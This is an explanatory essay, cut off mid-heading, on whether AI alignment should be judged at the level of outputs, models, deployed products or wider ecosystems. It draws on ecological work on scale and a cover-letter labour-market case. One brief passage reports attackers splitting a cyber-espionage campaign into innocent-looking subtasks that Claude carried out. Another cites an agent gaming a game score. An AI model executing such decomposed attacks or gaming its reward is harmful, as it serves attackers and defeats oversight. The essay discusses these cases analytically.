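# At what level of organization should an AI system's alignment be assessed?

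## The question and the four levels

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. It is also a property that a system can have to some degree, and anyone assessing it has to decide what to examine. A reviewer can examine a single answer, the trained model that produced it, the product a company built around the model, or the combined effect of all such products on the people who live with them. Biologists face a similar choice among what they call levels of organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) describes these as structures in which things at one level consist of things at the next level down. For example, cells form tissues, organisms form populations, and populations form communities. A finding that holds at one level can fail at another, and this may also be true of a finding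 that an AI system is aligned. The question has become practical because models now work for long periods and in teams, so nobody can judge them answer by answer. More than a billion people use them, so an effect too small to notice in one conversation can still change a market or an institution.

### A million good letters

Suppose a company sells job applicants a writing assistant that drafts a cover letter from a job advertisement and the applicant's work history. A million people use it. Every letter is honest, well written and fitted to the job, but after a year employers can no longer tell strong candidates from weak ones by their letters.

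The reviewer of one letter compares it with the applicant's work history, finds no false claim and passes it. The reviewer of the model sends it thousands of requests, including some from applicants who want to list a degree they never earned. The model refuses to invent the degree and helps with everything else, so it passes too. The reviewer of the product looks at how people use the drafts, and might well find something to fix. The freelance job site Freelancer.com introduced a similar tool in April 2023, and Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that applicants submitted over three quarters of the machine-drafted letters within a minute of clicking the tool's button. If the sender has barely read a letter, its honesty depends on the model alone. The product's reviewer could ask for a confirmation step and then pass the assistant as well.

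The reviewer of the labour market finds a loss that the others could not. Cover letters used to carry information because they took effort to write. Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from the same site and building on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling. In their model, tailoring a letter to a particular job takes able workers less effort, so they send better letters on average and employers can learn something about ability from the text. Before language models spread, a letter one standard deviation more customized helped an applicant as much as cutting the asking price by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. When an assistant customizes letters without effort from the applicant, the difference in effort disappears and employers lose that information, although no letter has become worse.

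Cui and colleagues measured the change as it happened, in 5.8 million applications over eight months. Using the tool raised a letter's textual match with the advertisement by 1.3 standard deviations. The link between that match and a callback (the employer opening a private conversation with the applicant) then fell by 52%. It also fell by 36% for applicants who did not use the tool. The researchers could not observe whether some of these applicants used ChatGPT instead, but the pattern is consistent with employers no longer trusting polished letters in general. Employers relied more on reputation scores from past jobs, whose link with callbacks rose by 22%.

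It is less clear how much damage this did. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carry no information, and found that employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a market can fill about as many jobs as before with different people. Even in the simulation, the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because nobody spends effort on letters and less able workers tend to have lower costs. The simulation is an extreme case, since letters on Freelancer.com kept about half their link with callbacks. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the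 variation in ability, so a reputation score is a poor substitute for letters that used to indicate ability.

Other markets may fare differently. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, reports experiments on hiring and start-up investment in which giving the writers ChatGPT lowered the accuracy of screening by 4% to 9%, but raised it among writers from non-English-speaking countries. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that as applicants with the same record differ more in their skill at embellishing applications, the best hiring rule eventually relies only on qualifications and work history. That rule disadvantages people looking for a first job. Qian and Yu propose a second route that admits some applicants with thinner records based on what they report about themselves. Employers can adopt this remedy, but the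 maker of the assistant cannot.

### What a system is aligned with

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts as a stated target requires. The target has to be stated because there are several different candidates. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, starts with instructions, where the system does what the user tells it to do. Taking instructions literally goes wrong, as it did for King Midas. Gabriel's modern example is an agent that learned to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly to collect points, never finishing the race. Intentions are a better target. An applicant who types "make me sound experienced" presumably does not intend to be caught lying at the interview. But people can intend harmful things or misjudge what would help them, so Gabriel moves on to preferences (those that behaviour reveals, and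 those a person would have if rational and informed), then the person's interests, and then values, the broadest and most contested target.

A developer can also write the target down. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them and behave safely. Because the text is public, outsiders can tell whether an odd response is a fault or intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model, while other policies cover the rest of the product. It also explains that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it wants its models to follow a ranked chain of instructions rather than pursue that goal on their own initiative. A model that followed such a specification would have no reason to withhold a good cover letter to protect the labour market.

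So the writing assistant does well when judged by instructions, by intentions and probably by a specification too. Gabriel's discussion of these goals deals mainly with one person and one agent, and a target that fits such a pair leaves out the other applicants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether only the user should count, or whether developers should also weigh the preferences, goals and well-being of others. A developer who decides that others count may have to judge the assistant differently, even though its letters haven't changed.

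*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues against skipping this step and calling the assistant misaligned because things turned out badly. It draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an act by what the person could have known at the time. A system can cause harm by accident even if it is aligned, or happen to cause none even if it is misaligned. If every bad result counted as proof of misalignment, any failure could be explained that way and no test could refute the explanation. This seems right, so the trouble in the labour market does not by itself show that the model is misaligned. It does raise the question of what target anyone had set for the market, though some researchers dispute that something that large can be called aligned at all.

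### The four levels

At the output level, a reviewer judges a single response or action on its own. At the model level, the reviewer judges the trained model's dispositions across all the inputs it may receive. A deployed system is a model together with its users, its oversight, and the prompts, memory, tools and interface that engineers call its scaffolding. A team of agents working on one task is also a deployed system. The AI ecosystem consists of all deployed systems and the people and institutions they affect.

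Researchers already make assessments at each of these levels. The benchmark IFEval scores whether a response follows the instructions in its prompt, which is an output-level judgement even when thousands of scores are averaged. At the model level, OpenAI has Model Spec Evals, a suite of scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. To assess ChatGPT as a deployed system, OpenAI had AI judges reread past conversations in which the user's mood had soured and look for a cause in what ChatGPT did. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. However, the method starts from unhappy users, so it would miss any problem in the conversations of a million satisfied applicants. The comparison of callbacks before and after the Freelancer.com tool assesses one part of the ecosystem.

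Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, want every claim of alignment to name the level at which its evidence was gathered. Their own levels, from lowest to highest, are model, response, interaction and deployment. They place the response above the model because a response depends on the prompt as well as the trained weights. They also divide the deployed system into two levels, with interaction covering the conversation and deployment covering the workplace around it. They include no higher level for the labour market.

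Level, the kind of thing being judged, is easily confused with scale, the size and resolution of the observation. Ecologists describe scale by its grain, the smallest unit an observation can tell apart, and its extent, the whole area or period it covers. A company that checks a million letters individually for false claims works at a huge extent but still assesses only the output level, because it never compares the letters with each other. Cui and colleagues studied a market, but only two job categories on one site for 240 days. They warn that they may have missed slower responses by workers and employers. This is a limitation of extent, which a longer study of the same market would address.

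Some philosophers of science would drop levels and keep scale. Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, argue that discrete levels impose a false uniformity on nature, whereas scale requires only measurement. The later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* replies that cells come in many sizes, and that no size can replace the concept of a cell. The same applies to AI in the case of the million letters, because reading any number of them individually does not amount to examining the market.

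### Emergent properties and composition

A letter can be accurate by itself, but whether it sets its writer apart depends on what the other applicants have sent and on how employers read the pile. The power to distinguish candidates is an emergent property, meaning one that a whole has because of how its parts interact and that no part has alone. Potochnik and McGill discuss the example of a living cell, which can replicate itself although none of its molecules can. Philosophers have sometimes required more of emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes C. D. Broad, who held in 1925 that even complete knowledge of the parts in isolation would not let anyone deduce the characteristic properties of the whole. The example of the letters doesn't depend on this stronger requirement, because someone who studied them in isolation would miss the problem, but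 someone who also knew how employers compare them could predict it.

A property composes if the whole has it whenever all the parts do. For example, if no letter in a pile contains a false statement, the pile contains none either. Alignment composes if a group of aligned parts is itself aligned. Großmann holds that in general it does not, so people have to establish alignment separately at each level of organization. The claim is that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, though particular targets, such as never stating a falsehood, may still carry over well enough.

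Grace Kind's *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) describes a case where composition failed. Attackers split a cyber-espionage campaign into small, innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic's model Claude carried them out without recognizing their purpose. Kind also sees some reason for optimism. Someone has to coordinate the whole plan, and if an aligned model with enough context does that job, it may recognize what it is being asked to run.

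### Why the levels do not nest neatly

Biological levels don't nest as neatly as the boxes inside boxes in textbook diagrams. Potochnik and McGill point out that an ecosystem contains loose molecules of food waste as well as populations. Blood counts as a tissue, yet it contains water and vitamins directly, not only as parts of cells.

A single AI model can be used in thousands of products. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two clinical tools built on an identical model. When asked about a drug interaction, one returns the model's first answer, while the other makes the model collect the patient's history, current medications and allergies before making a recommendation. Because the tools behave differently despite having the same weights, they treat deployed behaviour as a function of model, scaffolding and context together. Testing the model alone would not reveal the difference between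 the tools.

One product may also use several models. Kind notes that such a product will also include databases, connections to the internet and the code that coordinates the models. Reviewers who approved each model separately would not have read that code. The ecosystem also includes much that is not an AI system, such as the applicants who still write their own letters and the employers who decide how much weight to give a letter.

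## What ecologists learned about patterns that change with scale

Ecologists have dealt with this kind of problem for longer than AI researchers have. Wiens (1989), in *Spatial Scaling in Ecology*, describes investigators who asked the same questions over areas of different sizes, got conflicting answers and argued about them. A survey of nearly 100 field experiments had found that half used plots no more than a metre across, although the organisms under study differed greatly in size. Wiens attributes this partly to researchers copying their predecessors' plot sizes and partly to people preferring to study nature at the scale at which they experience it. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly complain that most tests of AI alignment examine single responses.

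### Grain and extent

Wiens compares a study's extent to the overall size of a sieve and its grain to the size of the mesh. Suppose a botanist maps the plants of one valley using square frames ten metres wide. The map can't show a clump two metres wide, because the plants in each frame are averaged. The botanist also can't use the map to predict what grows in the next valley without assuming that plants follow the same pattern there, and Wiens thinks ecologists already know that assumption is false. A study with a larger extent usually has a coarser grain too, because covering a continent in ten-metre frames is impractical.

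Changing either one changes how varied the landscape appears. With larger frames, more of the differences between small patches fall inside a single frame and average out, so the frames look more alike. With a wider extent, the frames cover new kinds of ground and look less alike. The effect of frame size also depends on the recording rule. Larger frames will drop rare plants from the list if a species must cover a certain share of the frame to count, but will add them if a single specimen is enough.

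### Two forest birds

Wiens's first example concerns two small insect-eating birds of North American hardwood forests, the Least Flycatcher and the American Redstart. Competition dominates on plots of four hectares, about six football pitches, where flycatchers chase and attack redstarts and keep them out of places where they would otherwise settle. Across the region, however, places with more flycatchers tend to have more redstarts. Habitat selection outweighs competition at this broader scale because both species prefer the same kind of deciduous forest.

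The fieldwork behind the example complicates it. Sherry and Holmes (1988), in *Habitat Selection by Breeding American Redstarts in Response to a Dominant Competitor*, studied redstarts and flycatchers at Hubbard Brook, an experimental forest in New Hampshire. In 1982 and 1983 they removed the singing male flycatchers from two plots of about four hectares. On three other plots, the flycatchers declined or vanished without intervention. Between 1981 and 1984, redstart males aged two or more increased on four of the five plots and held steady on the fifth, while their numbers fell on the control areas. On average, a plot gained one redstart territory for every five flycatcher territories it lost. Flycatchers returned to one of the cleared plots in 1985, and by 1987 older redstarts there had dropped from 4.25 territories to 1.5, counting territories that crossed the plot boundary as fractions.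 There were too few plots for significance tests, but slow changes in vegetation are unlikely to explain why redstarts moved in and then out again within a few years.

The total number of redstarts barely changed, though. Yearling males settled wherever older males were absent, including among the flycatchers. Sherry and Holmes found no scale at which total redstart numbers fell as flycatcher numbers rose. Among 46 states and provinces, those with more flycatchers tended to have more redstarts, with a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match.

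A surveyor who only counted birds would therefore have seen no sign of competition at any scale. The researchers detected it by separating older males from yearlings and watching what happened after the flycatchers had gone. Both halves of Wiens's example are right, but one is about where certain redstarts settle and the other is about how many birds there are, so the reversal comes partly from the change in what was measured and partly from the change of scale.

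### No single natural scale

No single one of these views shows the birds as they really are. Levin (1992), in *The problem of pattern and scale in ecology*, argues that there is no single natural scale at which to study ecological phenomena, because living systems vary over a range of scales. The scale an observer chooses filters what the observer can see. Levin counts every organism as an observer in this sense. For example, a plant whose seeds can lie dormant for years is less exposed to one bad season than a plant whose seeds must sprout at once.

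The causes of a pattern typically operate at a different scale from the pattern itself. Sometimes the pattern comes from the collective behaviour of a great many small units, and sometimes a larger-scale constraint imposes it. Levin concludes that ecologists should study how patterns and variability change as the scale of description changes, and should look for laws that say which details they can safely leave out. Wiens's other examples show how often the main influence changes:

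| What ecologists studied | Main influence at a fine scale | Main influence at a broad scale |
|---|---|---|
| Water loss from plants | Pores on the leaf | Climate |
| Decay of dead leaves | The type of leaf and the organisms that break it down | Climate |
| Which fish live on a reef | Chance events as young fish arrive | Perhaps habitat choice and the division of resources between species |

The change can be fairly abrupt. Up to about a kilometre, horizontal turbulence controls the distribution of phytoplankton, the tiny drifting plants of the sea. Over somewhat larger distances, their growth, grazing by small animals and vertical mixing of the water matter more. Beyond five kilometres, currents, eddies and upwelling control their distribution. Wiens uses the term "domain of scale" for a range over which a pattern stays the same or changes steadily in one direction. Researchers can extrapolate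 within a domain, but a correlation may disappear or change sign at its edge. They can look for an edge by grouping neighbouring plots into increasingly large blocks and noting the block size at which adjacent blocks suddenly differ most. Wiens warns that some phenomena have no edges, and that edges may move over time.

Ecologists have to choose the length of a study with the same care, because processes over large areas tend to be slow. A short study of a large system can seem to predict it very well because the system has had little time to change. Wiens compares this to taking two snapshots of a forest a few moments apart and using the first to predict the second.

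### More species in most places, fewer in the world

Bird counts are another case in which two opposite trends are both true. Studies of whether local biodiversity is declining had disagreed, and some had pooled sites whose areas differed by up to eight orders of magnitude. Jarzyna and Jetz (2018), in *Taxonomic and functional diversity change is scale dependent*, analyzed each scale separately. They used the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which observers make 50 stops along a route of about 40 km and record every bird they see or hear in three minutes at each stop. The analysis covered 494 species on 447 routes from 1969 to 2013 and corrected statistically for birds that observers missed. For the global scale, they used a separate list of 21 species lost since 1969, some of them only possibly extinct or surviving only in captivity.

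The number of species rose in about 90% of cells 50 km across. It also rose on average at every larger scale up to the continental United States, and fell only at the global scale.

Colonization explains how this can happen, because a place gains a species whenever a new one arrives. Suppose a country has ten counties, and a sparrow species and a wren species live in the first county and nowhere else on Earth. The sparrow spreads to the other nine counties and the wren dies out. Nine counties have gained a species and one has lost a species. The country and the world have each lost a species and gained none, because the sparrow was already counted in both.

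In a larger area, more of the movement takes place within its borders and adds no species to its list. A 50-km cell can gain a bird species from the next cell, but the continental United States can gain one only from outside its borders, such as an introduced species or one whose range shifts with the climate. Extinctions also become rarer as the area grows, since a species has to disappear from every part of it. In the survey data, colonizations exceeded extinctions at every scale below the globe. No species can arrive from outside the world, and new species evolve far too slowly to appear in 44 years, so the global colonization rate is zero and any extinction reduces the total.

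Some parts of the country did not follow the average. The southeastern United States lost species at local, intermediate and regional scales, and in the northeast local gains and losses added up to a regional decline. The world figure also covers different birds from those in the survey, although the argument about colonization doesn't depend on that.

A more serious limitation is that Jarzyna and Jetz recorded only which species were present, not how many birds there were, so a cell could gain species while losing most of its birds. Insect-eaters and ground-feeders also became a smaller share of the species at every scale, which raises concern about pest control even where the number of species rose. A longer list of local species therefore doesn't show that the local birds are doing well, let alone birds worldwide.

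### Hierarchy theory

Hierarchy theory is an attempt to explain why large systems have distinct levels. It began with *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist Herbert Simon. In many complex systems, the parts form clusters and interact more strongly within a cluster than between clusters, so researchers can study each cluster more or less by itself. Without the weaker interactions between clusters there would be no whole, and these interactions make the whole's behavior hard to predict, even for someone who knows all the parts and the laws that govern them.

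Allen and Starr's *Hierarchy* (1982) brought hierarchy theory into ecology. In a summary reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Hierarchy Theory*, Allen explains that higher levels change more slowly than lower ones and constrain them, while lower levels set the limits of what is possible. The physics of bone would allow a mammal to have six or seven digits on each foot, but its ancestry limits it to five. A researcher looks at the level below to explain how something happens and at the level above to explain why it matters.

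The birds at Hubbard Brook fit this well. The forest there was 70 to 75 years old and changed little from one summer to the next, and its mix of trees limited where either species would settle. The attacks, which occurred many times a day where territories overlapped, were the mechanism that sorted the birds within those limits. Lower levels can also influence higher ones. Wiens notes that vegetation responds to a region's climate and can in turn affect it.

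The levels of organization depend partly on the observer. O'Neill, Deangelis and colleagues (1987) argue in *A Hierarchical Concept of Ecosystems* that earlier definitions of an ecosystem each reflected one viewpoint and excluded others that were equally possible. An ecologist who studies populations will divide a lake differently from one who tracks the nutrients passing through it.

Allen also gives an example in which something at a higher level is smaller than something at a lower level. A population ranks above an organism by definition, but a population of skin parasites is smaller than the animal it lives on, and that animal is the parasites' landscape. Hierarchy theorists disagree about whether levels exist in nature. Allen's later work treats the question as irrelevant because people have access only to what they observe, while the biologist Stanley Salthe wanted the theory to describe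 real structures.

### Prediction across scales

Despite this theory, ecologists are still not good at predicting what they will find at one scale from what they know at another. Wheatley and Johnson (2009), in *Factors limiting our understanding of ecological scale*, reviewed 79 studies of wildlife and habitat, published between 1993 and 2007, that claimed to use more than one scale. On average, researchers chose about 70% of their scales arbitrarily, with no link to the animal's biology. Typically they based one scale on something real, such as the animal's home range, then added a larger and a smaller one that seemed reasonable.

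Researchers who choose the wrong scale can see a pattern that isn't there. If they trap animals on a small grid, for example, they may be unable to tell an animal that has moved away from one that has died.

Many of the studies also changed grain and extent together, so it was impossible to tell which had caused a difference in the results. Others changed what they measured, recording the height of a nest at the smallest scale and the size of forest patches at the larger ones. Wheatley and Johnson do not regard this as a comparison of scales. AI researchers could easily make the same mistake. A score for the honesty of single letters and a callback rate for a whole job market measure different quantities at different levels, so a gap between them does not show that honesty changed between levels.

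### How well the comparison fits AI

Most of the ecological evidence concerns space, and an AI system has no obvious equivalent of area. A reviewer can still vary the number of conversations examined or the length of time covered, and the lessons about grain and extent apply directly to those choices. They help less with moving from a model to a deployed system, because a reviewer can't learn what the tools, instructions and people add by fitting a curve to increasingly large samples of model output.

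Unlike the redstart, the model and the product around it were built by engineers, who can read the code that connects the two, change one part and run the system again. Wiens lists experiment and replication as possible at fine scales and difficult at broad ones. Developers can experiment at higher levels than ecologists before this becomes difficult, because they can copy a complete deployed system and test it thousands of times, though they can't do this with the labour market. O'Neill (2001), in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, criticizes ecologists for treating ecosystems as machines when they are adaptive and may be far from equilibrium. A writing assistant is a machine, but the market around it adapts as O'Neill's ecosystems do. Employers, for example, adapted when they began to rely on reputation scores.

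AI systems also don't follow the rule that higher levels change more slowly. A developer may keep the same trained weights for months, while an engineer can rewrite the product's system prompt in an afternoon. The theory's account of possibility and constraint fits AI better, since the model limits what the product can do, and the prompt and human oversight narrow it further.

Copying is probably the most important difference between ecosystems and AI systems. Wiens explains that patterns often look more predictable at broad scales because local differences average out. This averaging works when the places differ from one another. If thousands of products use one model, they may all make the same mistake, and adding more products will not cancel it out. Großmann raises a related concern that if AI systems replicate themselves, a single failure could affect many of them. A closer biological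 comparison is a region planted with a single variety of wheat, where one disease can destroy every field.

Some AI researchers have nonetheless reported findings that resemble the ecologists' own. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes dynamics that belonged to the interaction between AI agents rather than to any single agent, and concludes that aligning each agent does not determine what the group will produce. Resemblance is weak evidence about the cause, however. Most places gained bird species while the world lost some, because species can arrive in a place from elsewhere but none can arrive from outside the world. Applicants got better letters while employers lost information, because employers compare letters with each other. The bird counts show that such a reversal is possible, but to predict one for an AI system, a researcher would have to identify the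 mechanism that connects its levels.

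## Five ways a property changes between the parts and the whole

An ecologist who knows what happens on every small plot can estimate what happens across a region by adding up the plots, or by describing an average plot and treating the region as many copies of it. McGill (2015) argues in *Why scaling up is harder than you think* that both methods are usually difficult or inaccurate in ecology, because places differ from one another and effects are seldom proportional to their causes. People who assess AI use the same two methods when they reason from single outputs to a product or a whole market. Small invented examples can show at least five ways these methods fail. In most of the examples, the target is the user's instructions, so a failure is a task that the system did not do as asked.

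### Averaging a curved response

Suppose the alignment target is the user's interests, and a companion chatbot's harm to each user grows with the square of the hours that user spends on it each day. If everyone spends one hour a day, the average harm is 1 unit. If half the users stop and the other half spend two hours, average use is still one hour, but the harms are now 0 and 4, so the average harm is 2. Calculating the harm from average use would then give half the true figure.

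Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality. Denny, in *The fallacy of the average*, points out that biologists often measure how living things perform under average conditions, which seldom equals their average performance across a range of conditions. The direction of the error depends on the shape of the response. Each extra hour with the chatbot does more harm than the hour before, so uneven use raises the average harm. If each extra hour did less harm than the hour before, uneven use would lower the average, and if every hour did the same harm, uneven use would make no difference.

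Chesson, Donahue and colleagues (2003), in *Scale Transition Theory for Understanding Mechanisms in Metacommunities*, turn this fact into a method for ecologists. Their basic formula is:

mean of f(x) ≈ f(mean of x) + ½ f″(mean of x) × Var(x)

In this formula, x is whatever varies from place to place, and f is the local rule that turns x into an effect. The second derivative, f″, measures how sharply the rule curves, and Var(x) is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The first term gives the result if every place had the average x. The second is a correction that is zero if the rule is a straight line or if all the places are alike. For the chatbot, f″ is 2 and the variance in daily hours is 1, so the correction is 1 and the total is 2. The formula is exact for squares, but for most other curves it is an approximation that works best when the variation is small.

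Chesson and colleagues illustrate it with parasitoids, insects whose young kill the host they grow in. As parasitoids become more common, the share of hosts that escape falls steeply, then levels off. Suppose that 37% of hosts would escape at the average density of parasitoids, but that one patch has only 5% of that density and another has 195%. Then 95% of hosts escape in the first patch and 14% in the second, an average of 55%, which is close to the formula's 53%. If parasitoids become twice as common in both patches, only 14% of hosts would escape at the new average density. The true average is 46%, well above the formula's 38%.

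The correction can change whether the whole population is stable. In the standard model of hosts and parasitoids, numbers fluctuate sharply if the parasitoids spread evenly, but with enough variation between patches, the same local rule leads to a stable balance across the region.

*Applying scale transition theory to metacommunities in the field* (Melbourne, Sears and colleagues, 2005) reports a test of the method on algae growing on stones along 42 km of stream in south-eastern Australia. The researchers measured how fast algae grew at different densities in patches a few centimetres wide, and how fast insect larvae ate them. They also sampled how much the density varied along the stream. They calculated that the stream would support about 41% less algae than the patch-scale rules predict for an average patch. Most of the difference arose because growth slows as algae crowd together and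 the density was very uneven. The larvae's feeding rate also followed a curve, which offset part of the loss. A curve and variation matter only in combination, so the maker of the chatbot would need to know how hours of use vary between people as well as how harm rises with hours.

An average over places can also differ from an average over individuals. Chesson and colleagues show that the difference equals the covariance between the local rate and the local share of the population, which measures whether they rise and fall together. Suppose two products use the same model, and one fails in 1% of conversations and the other in 5%. The average failure rate across the two products is 3%, but if the better product has nine times as many conversations, 1.4% of all conversations fail. A regulator comparing products would want the first figure, and someone estimating how many people encounter a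 failure would want the second.

### A changing mix

The weights in such an average can change even when nothing else does. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all kinds of task, of each kind's share of the work multiplied by its failure rate. In the following invented case, a company upgrades its assistant, and staff respond by giving it more of their hard tasks:

| | Tasks before | Failures before | Tasks after | Failures after |
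|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 9 (1%) | 500 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Hard | 100 | 10 (10%) | 500 | 40 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 19 (1.9%) | 1,000 | 44 (4.4%) |

The assistant has become more reliable at both kinds of task, yet its overall failure rate has more than doubled. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the staff had kept to the old mix of tasks, the new version would have failed 1.5% of the time. That figure is the one to use when judging whether the upgrade made the assistant better, but a manager deciding how many people should check its work needs the actual overall rate of 4.4%.

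Ecologists found a similar reversal when studying invasive plants. Charles Elton argued in 1958 that communities with many species resist newcomers because the residents leave few openings. Small plots with more native species did tend to have fewer introduced ones, but in large areas the two numbers tended to rise together. In *The invasion paradox*, Fridley, Stachowicz and colleagues (2007) reviewed the support for both patterns and asked whether species-rich communities are more or less open to invasion.

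An explanation came from Shea and Chesson (2002), in *Community ecology theory as a framework for biological invasions*. Imagine a poor meadow and a rich meadow, with three plots in each. In the poor meadow the plots have 2, 3 and 4 native species and 4, 3 and 2 introduced species. In the rich meadow they have 7, 8 and 9 native species and 9, 8 and 7 introduced ones. Within each meadow, every additional native species goes with one fewer introduced species. Across all six plots the two numbers rise together, because the rich meadow has more of both. The arithmetic follows a general rule:

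total covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance between group averages

For the meadows this is −0.67 + 6.25, or about 5.6. The difference between the meadows swamps the competition inside them.

Davies, Chesson and colleagues (2005), in *Spatial heterogeneity explains the scale dependence of the native–exotic diversity relationship*, looked for the reversal in a Californian grassland. They recorded the plants in four one-metre-square plots at each of 96 sites, within an area of 550 by 350 metres. When they counted all the different species in an area, areas with more native species had fewer introduced ones at the two smaller scales and more at the two larger scales. But when they averaged the number of species per plot, the relationship was negative at all four scales. The reversal therefore depended on counting species over the whole area, whereas Shea and Chesson had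 considered the average.

Variation in soil depth seems to explain this. At the largest scale, areas where soil depth varied more had more species of both kinds, while average soil conditions had no detectable influence. But there were only six such areas, and the positive relationship became statistically significant only when the researchers redrew them as twelve smaller ones.

Later work has supported the paradox's positive correlation at large scales better than its negative correlation at small scales. Blowes (2026), in *Location‐scale models and cross validation to advance quantitative evidence synthesis*, reanalysed 204 correlations from 101 field studies. The correlation was positive on average and stronger in larger plots. Results varied most among studies covering the smallest areas. Guo (2022), in *Scale dependency in native–exotic richness relationships revisited*, proposes replacing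 "negative" with "non-significant" in Shea and Chesson's account of small scales. Guo thinks native plants can keep invaders small or scarce but rarely exclude a species entirely.

In *Resolving the invasion paradox*, Tomasetto, Duncan and Hulme (2019) still found a tendency towards negative relationships in small plots, and plot size explained most of the variation among the 161 relationships they examined. Much of the remaining variation depended on who did the study, which suggests that researchers' choices of site and design affect the results. A global comparison, *Non‐natives are linked to higher plant diversity across spatial scales* (2024), found more native species in invaded plots than in uninvaded ones at every scale, although it could not establish why. The trend with plot size is well supported, but a true reversal of sign is much less common than its fame suggests.

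Likewise, a worsening total for an AI system doesn't prove that the mix of tasks changed, because the model may have become worse. To tell which happened, a reviewer has to sort the tasks into groups and compare each group's results before and after the upgrade. The answer can depend on how fine the groups are. If the "hard" tasks in the table became harder after the upgrade, even the fall from 10% to 8% would understate the improvement.

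### Failures that come together

A total can also have the expected average and still behave very differently from one day to the next. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an assistant that has a 5% chance of failing on any given day. On average 50 fail. How far the number strays from 50 depends on whether they tend to fail together:

variance of the number of failures = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of assistants, p is the chance that each fails, and r is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The part before the square brackets comes from the assistants individually, and the part with r comes from the pairs. There are so many pairs that even a small correlation can dominate the result. When r is 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 7, so the number of failures will nearly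 always be between 30 and 70. When r is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 98.

A shared supplier could produce a correlation of 0.2. On four days out of five, the assistants fail independently, and about 50 fail each day. On the fifth day, they all depend on the same update, which has a 5% chance of being faulty. An average stretch of 100 days would have 80 ordinary days, 19 days with no failures and one day on which all 1,000 assistants fail. A reviewer who tested any one assistant would find a failure rate of 5% with or without the shared supplier.

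Adding more assistants helps only if their failures are unrelated. With a million assistants and no correlation, the standard deviation of the number of failures is less than half a percent of the average. With a correlation of 0.2, it stays at almost twice the average however many assistants there are. Chesson and colleagues describe the same contrast in living populations. The variance in local numbers grows in proportion to the average if individuals scatter by separate chance events, but with the square of the average if a shared environment determines where they gather. In the second case, large populations are as patchy in relative terms as small ones. Testing one model more thoroughly cannot reveal the correlation, because measuring it requires giving the same inputs to several systems and comparing their mistakes, as researchers have begun to do with real models.

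Independence also explains how a whole can be better than its parts. Suppose 11 reviewers check whether an answer follows its instructions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong only when at least six reviewers are wrong at once. This happens about 1.2% of the time, so the majority is right about 98.8% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

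The gain depends on the reviewers not always making the same mistakes, and on each being right more often than wrong. If the reviewers are 11 copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. If they all give the same answer on one occasion in five, as the assistants with a shared supplier did, the majority is right about 95% of the time, which means roughly four times as many errors as with independent reviewers. If each reviewer were right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the answers were written to mislead, a majority of 11 independent reviewers would be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than relying on one reviewer.

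### Thresholds

Some effects stay negligible until a total passes a limit. Consider a court office that can process 1,000 filings a day. When it receives 800, it clears them all by evening. Then people start using an AI assistant that drafts honest and complete filings, and the number rises to 1,200. The backlog follows a simple rule:

backlog tomorrow = backlog today + new filings − 1,000, or zero if that is negative

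The office now falls 200 filings further behind every working day. After 50 working days it has a backlog of 10,000, and a new filing waits two working weeks. The assistant did what each user asked, and the filing that took the total past 1,000 was no worse than the first one that morning. A reviewer reading the filings would find nothing wrong, whether the office received 800 or 1,200 a day.

Population biology has a threshold of this kind at a fitness of 1, where each individual leaves one successor on average. Chesson and colleagues use it to decide whether a new species can establish itself in a region. At a fitness of 0.98, a small founding population shrinks to about 13% of its size in 100 generations. At 1.02 it grows sevenfold, provided it is still too small for crowding to slow its growth. A field biologist could easily miss this difference of 0.04, but it determines whether the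 species dies out or spreads. The same difference between 1.52 and 1.56 would hardly affect whether the species survives.

Correlation can make a total more likely to exceed a limit. Suppose 18,000 people live in the court's district and each has a 5% chance of filing something on a given day, so the office can expect 900 filings. If people file independently, the standard deviation is about 29, and the number will pass 1,000 on fewer than one day in a thousand. If a correlation of just 0.01 links their decisions, perhaps because their assistants all remind them of the same deadlines, the standard deviation rises to about 390. A limit of 1,000 is then only a quarter of a standard deviation above the average, rather than more than three, so overloaded days can become routine although nobody files more often than before.

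The assistant's developer may not know that the limit exists. It depends on the court's budget and staffing, and on how many other companies sell similar assistants. Developers can't get these numbers by testing at the model level, but the court could provide them. That is a reason to ask the institutions that receive AI output how close they are to capacity.

### Who influences whom

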